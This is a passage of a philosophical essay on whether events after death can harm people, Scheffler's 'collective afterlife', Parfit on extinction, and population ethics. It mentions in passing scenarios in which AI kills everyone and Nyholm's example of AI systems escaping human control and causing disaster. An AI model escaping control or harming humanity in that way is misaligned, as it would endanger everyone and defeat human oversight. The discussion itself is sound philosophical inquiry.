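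Objective-list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Whether the fire makes Clara's life worse depends on what is on the list. If the list includes accomplishment, and an accomplishment is worth less when nothing comes of it, then her life is worse. The fire makes no difference if the list includes only the use of one's abilities, since she still did forty years of skilled work. Heathwood points out that theorists who count knowledge as a good may count false belief as an evil, in which case Clara's belief that the cure would reach patients is a small extra evil in her life.

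| Theory | Is the fire bad for Clara? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | Whether it changes her pleasures or pains |
| Unrestricted desire theory | Yes | Whether she wanted the cure to reach patients |
| Success theory | Yes | Whether she wanted her own work to succeed |
| Objective-list theory | Perhaps | Whether the list includes anything a later fire can spoil |

The success theory implies that, for most people who hope humanity will survive, its extinction after their deaths would not be bad for them. Anna may badly want people to be alive in 2200, but that desire is about those people. Saying that she wants to live the life of someone whose species survives does not make it a desire about herself. Parfit considers the same move in the case of the exile, and compares it to saying that Confucius changed when Parfit cut himself shaving, since it then became true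 of Confucius that he had lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. The catastrophe of 2090 could still be bad for Anna if she had spent her career trying to prevent it.

Some desire theorists would not allow even this. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that can happen only while the person exists. This rules out all posthumous harm, including any harm to Clara from the fire. He proposed the restriction because he found it hard to see how anything after a person's death could contribute to that person's self-interest. Someone who finds Clara's case persuasive will think his restriction is mistaken, so it is difficult to settle the theory of well-being first and then use it to decide whether events after a death can be good or bad for the person who died.

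### When could the fire have harmed her?

If the fire harms Clara, it seems fair to ask when. A few philosophers answer that it harms her when it happens, although she no longer exists. Apart from the problem that there is no one left to harm, this answer has trouble with desires about the past. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new baseball fan who learns that the Los Angeles Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won it, but they lost. If a frustrated desire harms a person at the time of the event it concerns, Fabienne was worse off in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

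Pitcher answers that posthumous events harm people while they are alive, during the time when they have the relevant desire. On his view, Clara was worse off throughout the years she hoped for the cure. Critics say that this puts the cause after its effect. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* compares it to being able to "reach back through the decades and pop great-granddad on the nose".

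Defenders reply that a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing any change in it. Heathwood's example is Mia, who smokes a cigarette, announces that it is her last, and smokes another five years later. The second cigarette makes it true that the first was not her last, but it has no causal effect on the past. In the same way, the fire makes it true that Clara was working on a cure that would never reach anyone. Feinberg held that such things were true all along, though nobody could yet know them.

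This seems a good answer to the charge of backward causation, but the proposed date is still odd. It implies that on a happy afternoon in her laboratory, twenty years before her death, Clara was already worse off because of the fire. The philosopher David Velleman objects that we think of how well someone is doing now as a fact about the present, not as a relation between the present and her future.

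It may be better to give posthumous harm no date. The deprivation account compares whole lives, and one life can be worse than another without being worse on any particular day. A disappointing last chapter makes a novel worse without making its earlier pages worse. Heathwood objects that it looks arbitrary to say that only posthumous harms have no date, since headaches are clearly bad for people while they have them, and mockery of a living person seems to harm him when it happens.

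Changes of mind raise another problem. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to spend his fiftieth birthday riding a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants this at fifty, he isn't harmed if nobody takes him. The dead no longer want anything either, which suggests that ignoring their past desires doesn't harm them. One answer is that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, whereas Clara's desire had no such condition. Heathwood doubts that this is enough, because even if the boy had insisted on riding whether or not he still wanted to, it would be strange to say that he is worse off at fifty for not riding.

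Perhaps the missed ride is a harm but no longer gives anyone a reason to act, because it is in the past. One of Parfit's cases supports treating past harms this way. A patient does not know whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow, and he hopes he had the ten hours, because they would be over. But if we treat Clara the same way, a firefighter who could save her notes has no reason to do so on her behalf, since any harm to her occurred in years that have already passed. Posthumous harm would then exist but hardly matter. Those who think it does matter can answer that discounting past disappointments is less clearly rational than discounting past pain, and that other people need not share the patient's indifference to his past suffering.

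### Taylor's denial

The philosopher James Stacey Taylor, a thoroughgoing Epicurean, argues in a 2012 book that death does not harm the person who dies, that later events cannot do so either, and that nobody can wrong the dead. Olick (2013) reviews his argument in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*. Taylor accepts that we can correctly call a man a murderer when the proof emerges only after his death, but he thinks that describing someone's past is different from making that person worse off.

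Heathwood thinks the gap is easy to close. If having a frustrated desire is bad for a person, and the fire makes it true that Clara's desire was frustrated, then she was worse off, and the fire need not influence the past in any further way. The argument is valid, but Taylor would reject its first premise because he believes that a person's well-being depends only on her pleasures and pains. Much of the dispute over time and causation therefore depends on the older dispute over hedonism.

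To explain why posthumous harm seems real to so many people, Taylor distinguishes a harm *to* a person, which makes her experiences worse, from a harm *for* a person, which defeats her interests. The fire is a harm for Clara but not to her. Olick suspects that there is no real difference between the two, since people's projects are central to who they are even when they are meant to benefit others. But the distinction lets Taylor say that the fire defeated something Clara valued "independently of any considerations of her own well-being". So even on Taylor's Epicurean view, she could care about the cure for reasons unrelated to how her own life went.

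### Caring about what does one no harm

Luper (2004), in *Posthumous harm*, draws a bleaker conclusion from views like Taylor's. He argues that if nothing that happens after we die can harm us, it is irrational to worry about what will happen to our good name or our projects after that. This would follow if it were rational to care only about what affects one's own well-being. But that is a version of the self-interest theory, and the man who knowingly dies to save several others is a counterexample to it.

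In one of Parfit's examples, an avalanche kills an exile's child. On the success theory, her death is not bad for *him*. Yet he would not be mistaken to want her to live, or to give up everything he owned to have someone move her out of the valley, because he would be doing it for her sake. If a philosopher convinced him that her death would not affect his own well-being, he would have no less reason to save her. The same is true if he expects to die before the avalanche.

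The philosopher Bernard Williams called a desire *categorical* if it does not depend on the person being alive. Some desires do depend on this. For example, a woman who wants to die may still want food and clothing for as long as she lives. But a father's desire that his daughter have a good start in life is categorical, and it may even give him a reason to stay alive so that he can help her.

Luper's conclusion is more plausible for some posthumous concerns than for others. A man who wants strangers to admire him for centuries seems to want something for himself, and if no event after his death can benefit him, we can fairly ask what he hopes to gain. Clara can give a better answer, because her cure would have saved the children, and that would have been good for them whether or not it benefited her.

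## Would our lives lose their point if no one came after us?

Clara could spend forty years working on a cure because she assumed there would be sick children to give it to. In lectures at Berkeley in 2012, Scheffler asked what would happen to people like her, and to everyone else, if they could no longer assume that humanity would go on. He calls the continued life of other people after one's own death the *collective afterlife*. He thinks much of what matters to us now depends on it, though we seldom notice this because we have never had to do without it.

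### The asteroid and the last generation

In the *doomsday scenario*, you know that you will live a normal life span and that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Anna, who dies forty years before AI kills everyone, is in a milder version of this position.

The end of the earth would end torture and genocide as well as love and friendship, and it is not obvious whether the bad it would end outweighs the good. Scheffler thinks hardly anyone would try to work this out before feeling dismay at the news. He takes this to suggest that we do not care only about getting the best consequences. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, doubts that inference, since people may simply assume that the good in human life outweighs the bad.

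The dismay is closely tied to what valuing something involves. On Scheffler's account, people who value something believe it is valuable, are prone to certain emotions about it, feel that those emotions are deserved, and treat facts about it as reasons to act. A woman who values her village choir is proud when it sings well, thinks the pride is warranted, and goes to rehearsals even in bad weather. She will normally also want the choir to last. She won't be able to look after it once she dies, so she trains younger singers.

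People who hand things on in this way also gain what Scheffler calls a personalised relation to the future. They can picture the world after their death as a place where they would know people and feel at home if they were still there. Friends and children make this possible, as do nations and traditions, which last much longer, but the asteroid would destroy all of them at once.

Knowing about the asteroid would also affect what people did with the rest of their lives. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value lies in the many people it would help over a long period. A researcher who knew the asteroid was coming might see less reason to go to the laboratory, care less how the work went, and stop believing that it was worth doing.

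One could object that this is only common sense, because nobody keeps working towards a goal they know is impossible. Scheffler agrees, but he finds it surprising that everyone else's death would make a medical researcher's work pointless when her own death does not. She works happily today although she expects to die before anyone finds a cure.

In the doomsday scenario, everyone we love who outlives us dies suddenly a month after we do, and horror at that could account for our whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), set in 2021, in which no baby has been born anywhere for more than 25 years. In this *infertility scenario*, people can live out their natural lives, and humanity ends when the last of them dies of old age. There is no particular child to grieve for, because the missing people never exist. If we still find the prospect terrible,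 something other than fear for our families must explain it.

James imagines a bored and depressed population. Suicides increase, people dote on dolls and pets, and the British government opens pornography shops to revive interest in sex. Scheffler thinks a wide range of activities would be at risk, though he does not insist on James's details.

| Kind of activity | Example | What the infertile world takes away |
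|---|---|---|
| Work towards distant goals | Cancer research, earthquake safety | Nearly everyone who would have benefited |
| Creative and scholarly work | A novel, a military history of Bulgaria | Future readers |
| Keeping up a tradition | Religious study, a regional cuisine | Anyone to pass it on to |
| Working for a group | Securing the future of a people or nation | The group itself |
| Raising a family | Having a child | The possibility |
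| Ordinary pleasures | Food, sex, music, nature | Perhaps the place these have in a good life |

The last row is the most speculative. Scheffler suggests that we may understand a whole human life as one link in a chain of generations. If so, we cannot assume that an excellent dinner or an evening with a good book would mean the same to people who knew the chain was about to end.

### What the afterlife conjecture claims

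Scheffler's *afterlife conjecture* is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them, and become emotionally detached from them. The conjecture does not specify which activities would be affected.

This is a prediction about people's attitudes, and those attitudes might be mistaken. To find out what they commit people to, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being offering to cure everyone's apathy. It could restore future generations, or it could give everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe there will be some. Most people would consider the drug a poor substitute. They seem to think the value of their work depends on whether they will actually have successors, not just on whether they believe they will.

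People who came to see their work as pointless because no one would come after them could still be wrong. Scheffler thinks they would be right about cancer research, but he is less certain about scholarship. If a historian of Bulgaria lost heart, he might be overlooking the value his research still had, or he might have discovered that its value had always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

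Some things would clearly still matter. People in agony would want relief as much as ever, and friendship would keep much of its importance. People would also care enormously about the loss of the collective afterlife. Playing a game like Monopoly would be no more pointless than before, although Scheffler wonders whether people would still enjoy games once they had so little serious business to escape from.

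Scheffler also considers whether the reaction might just be disappointment. The people in James's novel grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas we grow up knowing that we will die. Perhaps a generation that had always known it would be the last would be as calm about extinction as we are about our own deaths. Scheffler accepts that the shock would make things worse, but he finds it at least as plausible that such people would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Both views are guesses, and thinking harder about the scenario is unlikely to settle which is right.

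Another suspicion is that people in the infertile world would be worried about themselves. When the youngest grew old, there would be nobody to nurse them, grow their food or run the power stations. Scheffler asks us to suppose that well-programmed robots would do all this, and he does not believe that people could then face the end of humanity calmly. The novel alone cannot show that he is right, because James's characters do fear for their old age. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, points out that the novel's society breaks down partly because people hoard goods for the years when no young workers will be left. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film of the book, the factions go on fighting after a baby is born.

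Critics who accept the conjecture can also disagree about what people would miss. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin was one of four commentators on the lectures. According to *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing (2014)*, a set of reading notes on her commentary, she suggests that people would be dismayed mainly by the end of valuing as a general human practice, rather than by the loss of the particular things they value. This would explain why someone can accept that nobody will sing her choir's repertoire in 2300 but cannot accept that nobody will sing at all.

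### Do strangers matter more to us than our own survival?

Scheffler infers from the infertility scenario that, in certain respects, the coming into existence of people we do not know matters more to us than our own survival and that of everyone we love. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and we do not treat this as an emergency. In the infertile world, the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that no one replaces them, yet people regard this as a catastrophe.

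Scheffler says that our ability to find things worthwhile is more vulnerable to the end of humanity than to our own deaths. He does not say that people would usually do more to save humanity than to save themselves. He adds that he would rather die early and have humanity survive than live longer as the only human on earth, but this choice shows mainly that he doesn't want to live alone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, one of Scheffler's commentators, suggested a variant in which the longer life is spent among other people and humanity perishes when you die. Anyone who would still choose to die early so that humanity survives must care about more than having company.

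Hiller argues that the comparison is fallacious, because the infertile world contains two losses. The people in it will die, *and* nobody will come after them. He illustrates the mistake with invented values:

- 11,000 for a world in which the present generation lives on indefinitely and new generations keep coming;
- 10,000 for the world as we know it, in which we die and others follow;
- 100 for the infertile world, in which we die and nobody follows.

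Giving up our own indefinite survival lowers the value by 1,000, and then giving up future generations lowers it by 9,900. These figures don't show that we value future generations almost ten times as much, because the size of each loss can depend on which comes first. For example, a traveller might cross a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Both fruits together are worth 110 to him, the oranges alone are worth 100, and having neither is worth 0 because he will die. If he loses the apples first, they seem to be worth only 10 and the oranges 100. If he loses the oranges first, the figures can be the other way round, so they show only that he needs some fruit.

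To compare the two losses fairly, we would also have to consider a world in which nobody now alive ever dies of old age and no one else is ever born. Hiller suspects that most people, if they had to choose between that world and the present one, would keep themselves and their families alive. He admits that this is an armchair conjecture too.

The objection succeeds against the claim about what matters *more*. Scheffler comes close to granting it when he discusses religious believers. He allows that, to go on finding their lives worthwhile, people may need to expect either their own survival after death or the survival of others, as with the apples and oranges. But the objection does not defeat the afterlife conjecture, because people who do not believe in a personal afterlife have only the survival of others to rely on.

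The philosopher Mark Johnston adds, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, that Scheffler asks us to imagine the end of humanity vividly but leaves the deaths of our loved ones abstract. To make both vivid, Johnston supposes that everyone you care about is in a prison that bombs will destroy in sixty minutes. You can free them to live out their natural lives, but then a doomsday device will wipe out humanity once the last of them has died. Because the rest of humanity vastly outnumbers your friends, mild goodwill towards so many people could decide the matter. So he also imagines belonging to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity, and having to choose between the tribe and a few further generations of everyone else. He says he does not know what he would do.

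Two more of the commentators, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, objected to Scheffler's remark that the infertility scenario shows the limits of our egoism. If the end of humanity would stop me from enjoying my life, I have a selfish reason to want humanity to continue. Boston Review reports Scheffler's reply that the word "egoism" matters little, and that it would be remarkable enough if we were so dependent on strangers. Johnston notes, however, that a selfish reason may not extend far into the future. Anna might need humanity to outlast her by a few generations to keep up her spirits, but this gives her no reason to mind what happens in the year 3000. Someone who cares about people living then must have some other reason.

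### Would people really lose heart?

The conjecture concerns human psychology, so evidence could in principle confirm or refute it. Most of the relevant research is indirect. Hiller reports that economists and psychologists largely agree that people steeply discount benefits to future generations, and he takes the world's carbon emissions as a sign of the same indifference. But some researchers think people discount benefits to later generations much as they discount later benefits within their own, in which case the discounting may reflect ordinary impatience. Other psychologists study *generativity*, a concern for the next generation. The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson thought people develop it as they grow older, partly from a wish to leave a legacy, and later work by Dan McAdams supports the idea that many people have it.

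Neither line of research tests the afterlife conjecture directly. A man may refuse to pay a higher fuel tax to help people in 2200 and still be devastated to learn that no one will be alive then. Experiments on legacy motives have a similar limit. If volunteers give more to an environmental charity after writing about how they would like to be remembered, this shows that thoughts of a legacy can make people generous, but not that they would stop composing music or going to work if nobody were going to remember anyone.

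A direct test would have to measure how worthwhile people found their activities before and after they became convinced that humanity would soon end, while their own life expectancy stayed the same. People who come to believe that AI will kill everyone do not provide this test, because many of them expect to die too. If they become listless, like the characters in James's novel, the cause could be the belief that they have only five years to live, rather than the expected end of humanity.

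The Cold War is an imperfect precedent for the prospect of human extinction. In *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler (2020) describes how calmly some Americans viewed nuclear war around 1960. A report for the Eisenhower administration suggested that such a war might give citizens a chance to be heroic, and magazines pictured families climbing out of their shelters a few days later to rebuild. This alarmed the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, who argued in 1961 that nuclear war would destroy the meaning of individual deaths and lives by breaking the chain of generations in which people hope to leave something behind. But the optimists expected survivors, so they are hardly a counterexample to Scheffler.

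### Should they lose heart?

Wolf's main objection is about how people *ought* to react. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she agrees that the news would be deeply unsettling at first, but sees no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still make beautiful things, become wiser and help one another. She also expects some to find new solidarity in facing the end together.

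Timmerman develops this into an argument that the end of humanity need not make most people's lives worse overall. A cancer researcher who learned that she belonged to the last generation would lose much of the value she had expected from her work. But she could move to work that helps people already alive, and if her life then contained as much value as she had originally expected, the move would have made up for her loss. Over a billion people were living in extreme poverty by the figures he uses, and a person of moderate means could save many lives by giving to the right charities. Money now spent on distant goals would also become available. He also observes that most people already have jobs that serve the living, such as driving a bus, and that this work would still be needed.

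Timmerman's conditions are generous. Most people must have many years left, and society must not fall apart. These conditions would hold for a while in a well-run infertile world, but not if AI were going to kill everyone in eighteen months. Compensation would also be harder for some people than for others. Timmerman mentions would-be parents, who may have chosen their homes, careers and partners with children in mind. Primary school teachers would also soon have nothing to do.

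Altshuler reports that Scheffler later replied that people who have the means to take up future-oriented projects often do so. If he is right, the number of jobs in medical research is a poor guide to how many people care about such projects. A bus driver, for example, may spend her weekends restoring a canal or teaching her grandchildren to sing.

Timmerman also challenges the idea that extinction would take the value out of activities that were never meant to last. In one example, a sculptor named Alice accepts a commission to carve a block of ice for a single evening. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it afterwards. Halfway through carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will see the sculpture and admire it just as much, so it is hard to see why her work should now be worth less.

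The example is persuasive about that one sculpture, but few artists work only in ice. Altshuler argues that art takes long, laborious work, and that artists usually have some audience in mind even when they never show anyone the result. He thinks they would find it harder to keep going without any future audience. He finds a deeper version of this point in the French existentialist Simone de Beauvoir, who held that whatever we finish is only a starting point for someone else. An engineer builds a bridge for others to cross, and a scholar writes for others to disagree with. On her view, no one has to take up a project, but it must be possible for someone to do so. Alice's sculpture could meet this condition that same night if one of the guests went home and started sculpting.

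People can also regret the end of humanity without thinking that their own lives have become worse. Timmerman imagines that astronomers have overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings will soon appear on a distant planet and flourish there for hundreds of millions of years. The astronomers then discover that a black hole will swallow the planet before that happens. Nobody on earth is worse off, but it would be callous to feel nothing. Cholbi similarly argues that people can hope humanity continues without sharing the attitudes Scheffler describes. Someone who cared only about experiences and good consequences, and had no wish to preserve traditions or feel at home in the future, would have at least as much reason to hope for it.

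### Humanity must end some day anyway

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor tells him that this won't happen for billions of years. The scene raises an awkward question for Scheffler. If humanity's ending soon would make our activities lose their value, why doesn't the certainty that it will end eventually do the same?

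Scheffler's answer is mostly psychological. We seem to need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after us, but not forever, and he is not sure we have a reason for this need. He suspects that we do not know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters. He grants that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's death. Wolf argues, conversely, that since Alvy should plainly do his homework even though everything will end in the distant future, people who face a nearer end should go on learning and creating too.

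Johnston thinks the puzzle threatens to turn human history into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Suppose our lives can be worthwhile only if some worthwhile lives come after them. The last generation has no successors, so its lives are not worthwhile. But then the generation before it fails the condition too, and so on back to the first humans. Scheffler makes only the weaker claim that we need humanity to have a future. Johnston doubts that anyone can comfortably stop at that claim, since a future in which people survived as docile food for aliens would be at least as demoralising as no future. He escapes the regress by pointing to goods whose value doesn't depend on successors, such as eating, dancing, talking with friends and helping someone in distress.

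The regress also requires that the value of each generation's lives depend entirely on the next generation. If each generation's lives instead have 50 points of value of their own, plus half the value of the next generation's lives, the last generation has 50 points, the one before it has 75, and the one before that has 87.5. A generation with ten more after it has over 99.9 of a possible 100. On these invented figures, people near the end lose much of the value and people far from it lose almost none, so a boy in Brooklyn could reasonably fear an asteroid next year without worrying about the expansion of the universe.

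The same figures help show where Scheffler and Wolf disagree. Scheffler grants that friendship and relief from pain would keep their value, and Wolf grants that some projects would be lost. As Altshuler says, they and the other critics often disagree mainly about how many projects would keep their value and how much of it they would keep. Wolf would put the number of projects that keep their value well above 50.

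### When our own projects do the damage

Nobody is to blame for the asteroid or the infertility, but in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life and What Happens After We Die*, Nyholm considers cases in which people's own projects harm those who come later or prevent them from existing. His examples are climate change, war and AI systems that escape human control. He thinks "meaningless" is too weak a word for such projects, since it fits activities like spending an afternoon staring at a wall. He says they have *anti-meaning*, which is the opposite of meaning in the way that misery is the opposite of happiness.

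Nyholm assumes that the meaning of an activity depends on how it fits into a larger picture and on its actual effects. Good intentions can make someone a good person, but they are not enough to make her work meaningful. If a team built an AI system that did a great deal of good for twenty years and then caused a disaster after its designers had died, their work would, on his view, be meaningful in the short term and at least partly anti-meaningful in the long run. People who want their lives to have meaning therefore have a reason to care about risks that will outlive them, even if nothing that happens after their deaths can make them less happy.

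A drawback of this view is that the meaning of a life's work can depend on luck. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and disobeyed his orders to pass the warning on, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Nyholm considers this act very meaningful, although Petrov received little recognition for it in his lifetime. If Petrov had followed his orders and war had broken out, Nyholm would call the work of the engineers who built the system anti-meaningful, even though their intentions and the faulty system they built would have been the same. Only Petrov's decision would have been different.

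## Is it bad if future people never come to exist?

The nuclear war that Petrov may have prevented would probably have left some people alive. In a book published the following year, Parfit asked how much their survival would matter. He compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people and one that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best outcome and extinction the worst, but which is greater, the difference between peace and the first war or the difference between the two wars?

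If a war killed 99 percent of the eight billion people alive, 7.92 billion would die, and killing everyone else would add 80 million deaths. So if only deaths count, the difference between peace and this war is greater than the difference between this war and extinction. Parfit expected most people to say the first difference is greater, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

His reason was what survivors of the 99 percent war and their descendants might go on to do after rebuilding. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

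Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who care about the total amount of happiness, would regret the happiness that never came about. Others see little value in this total but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret losing the highest achievements, which still lay ahead. Parfit was especially hopeful about his own subject, non-religious ethics. He said that many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960, which made it the youngest and least advanced of the sciences.

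His comparison assumes that the survivors would recover. Suppose they had only a 40 percent chance of doing so, and that peace would have made a long future certain. The war that killed 99 percent of people would then destroy 60 percent of the future's expected value, and the deaths of the survivors would destroy the remaining 40 percent. Even someone who cared only about the long-run future would have to say that the step from peace to near-extinction was bigger than the step from near-extinction to extinction.

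### What the public says

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked the public about a version of this comparison. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe that killed 80 percent of people instead of 99 percent, a change meant to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80 percent and 100 percent.

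In the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. The first was the plain comparison. In the second, the victims were zebras, and in the third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the fourth, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction and go on to a long future. In the fifth, they described that future as a utopia without war, crime or sadness. They then repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and two of them with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

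| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. As Parfit expected, most people did not find it uniquely bad at first. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences unless reminded of them. A short reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. The sterilisation result is less certain, because the American figure did not differ significantly from the figure for the plain comparison.

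Most people may care a lot about the lost future even if they don't find extinction uniquely bad. For someone who counts only deaths, the step to near-extinction is four times as bad as the step from there to extinction, because the first kills 80 percent of humanity and the second kills the remaining 20 percent. To judge the second step worse, a person has to think the loss of the future is worse than the deaths of another 60 percent of humanity, or nearly five billion people. A participant who thought the loss of the future was as bad as three billion deaths would still appear in the table among those who did not find extinction uniquely bad.

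The utopian version has a different weakness. In a short critique, The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions evaluations of published research, asked whether its wording steers participants towards an answer. Participants read that people would be much happier than today "in every conceivable way" and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, but they read nothing on the other side. The result does show that most people think the quality of the future is relevant, but not what they think of extinction given the future they expect, since the Americans in an earlier part of the research expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

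No independent team seems to have repeated the three-way comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked a simpler question, whether extinction within a century would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent said it would be bad and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. The Americans' strongest reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The first two concern more than the harm to those who die. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues for society to work on, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

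### Making people happy or making happy people

Surveys can't show who is right. The impersonal case for Parfit's answer is that a happy life is good, so a world with more happy lives is better, other things being equal. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer imagines a button that would create billions of happy people, with happy descendants, on lush planets. He thinks we would have a significant reason to press it if doing so had no downside.

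On this view, extinction is like failing to press the button, except that eight billion people also die. Suppose each of them loses forty good years, for a total of 320 billion years of life. If humanity would otherwise have lasted just ten thousand more years with a steady population of ten billion, the people who never exist would have had 100 trillion years, over three hundred times as many. The difference would be larger if humanity would have lasted longer.

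In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) argued that even utilitarians need not think this way. They want everyone who exists to be as happy as possible, but that doesn't imply anything about how many people there should be. He pointed out that the greatest happiness of the greatest number does not mean the greatest happiness *and* the greatest number. Decades later, he described his main point as a contrast between making people happy, which utilitarianism requires, and making happy people, which it does not.

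If nobody presses Pummer's button, nobody on those planets has been wronged or has missed anything, because there is nobody there. Many people already think this way about families. The philosopher John Broome describes a couple who stay childless because they expect to have better lives without children. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* explains that people commonly think the couple do nothing wrong. Many people would add that the child's potential happiness did not give the couple even a slight moral reason to have the child.

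Narveson's view denies only that the absence of people is itself a loss, so the future can still matter. In one of Parfit's examples, a man leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later. If that child was going to exist anyway, the man has harmed her as surely as if she had been alive when he dropped the glass.

The impersonal view also has a well-known problem. Its simplest form, the *total view*, ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them. Suppose a life barely worth living scores 1 and a wonderful life scores 100. Ten billion wonderful lives add up to 1 trillion, but two trillion lives barely worth living add up to 2 trillion, so the total view ranks the larger population higher. Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. His formulation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, is that for any population of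 at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows why it is hard to replace the total view with the claim that quality matters more than quantity. The example begins with ten billion people at level 100. Another ten billion are then added at level 40, whom the first group can never reach or hear of. This is worse for nobody, and the extra people are glad to be alive. Natural changes then bring all twenty billion to level 80. This seems to be an improvement, because the worse-off people gain 40 each and the better-off lose only 20. Anyone who agrees, and who also thinks that adding the extra people made things better, must prefer twenty billion people at 80 to ten billion at 100. Repeating these steps often enough leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

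Someone who regrets extinction can still try to resist the conclusion that there should be as many people as possible. They might hold that ten billion happy people are much better than none, but that each further billion adds less. Many people seem to share this instinct. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to choose between happy civilisations that differed only in size and had no shortage of resources. On average, participants preferred ten thousand inhabitants to one thousand, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. These preferences illustrate that one can value the existence of future people without wanting to maximise their number, though they are not a theory and do not resolve Parfit's paradox.

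### The non-identity problem

The person-affecting view has trouble with choices that determine who will exist. In Parfit's example, a girl of fourteen decides to have a child, though she can give the child only a poor start in life. Suppose this child's life will be at level 60. If she waited several years, she could have a child whose life would be at level 90. Most people think it would be better if she waited. But the later child would be a different person, from a different egg and sperm. The first child cannot complain that he would have been better off if his mother had waited, because then he would not have existed, and his life is worth living.

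Whole societies face the same problem. Suppose that under a policy of conserving natural resources, five billion people in the distant future would have a quality of life of 80, while under a policy of using them up, five billion people would have a quality of life of 50. A major policy affects whom people meet and when they conceive their children, so over time the two possible populations would have fewer and fewer people in common. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries they would have none. He asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

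The people at level 50 therefore would not exist without the policy that made their world poorer. If an outcome can be bad only by being bad for someone, we cannot object to that policy on their behalf. Parfit found this very implausible. In a later talk, he defended the No-Difference View, that such effects are just as bad as if they were worse for particular people. He had hoped everyone would accept this view, but admitted that not everyone had.

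Parfit's own position is uncomfortable too. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. His mother had been fourteen when he was born, and though their early years had been hard, his life was now well worth living. He asked whether the politician was suggesting that it would have been better if he had never existed. Parfit thinks the politician was suggesting exactly this, and that we should agree. He adds that this does not make the man's existence bad, and need not mean that the man or his mother ought rationally to regret it, though she should perhaps feel some moral regret.

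The non-identity problem does not settle whether extinction is bad, though defenders of the impersonal view sometimes treat it as if it did. The principle that most directly explains the girl's case is that, if the same number of people will live either way, an outcome is worse when its people have worse lives than the people who could have existed instead. This principle does not cover extinction, which changes the number of people from billions to none. Parfit said that a full solution would need a further theory, which he called Theory X and did not find. The non-identity problem does weaken one argument for being calm about extinction, which is that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody.

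### Happy lives and miserable lives

Narveson's view also needs to explain why it is wrong to create people who will suffer terribly. Suppose a couple know that any child they have this year will live at level −50, in constant agony, and that any child they have next year will live at level +50. Nearly everyone thinks the agony is a strong reason not to have a child this year, but far fewer think the happiness obliges the couple to have one next year. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the *asymmetry*. It already appears in *Utilitarianism and new generations*, where Narveson concluded that, as far as the children's own welfare was concerned, utilitarians could have a duty to avoid having children but not a duty to have them.

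The view that the interests of merely possible people do not count leads to a circle, which *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes. If a couple could have a child who would live in agony, she is only possible while they have no plans to have her, so her agony does not count and they may create her. Once they decide to create her, she is a future person whose agony does count, so they must not. If they then change their minds, she is merely possible again, and they may create her after all.

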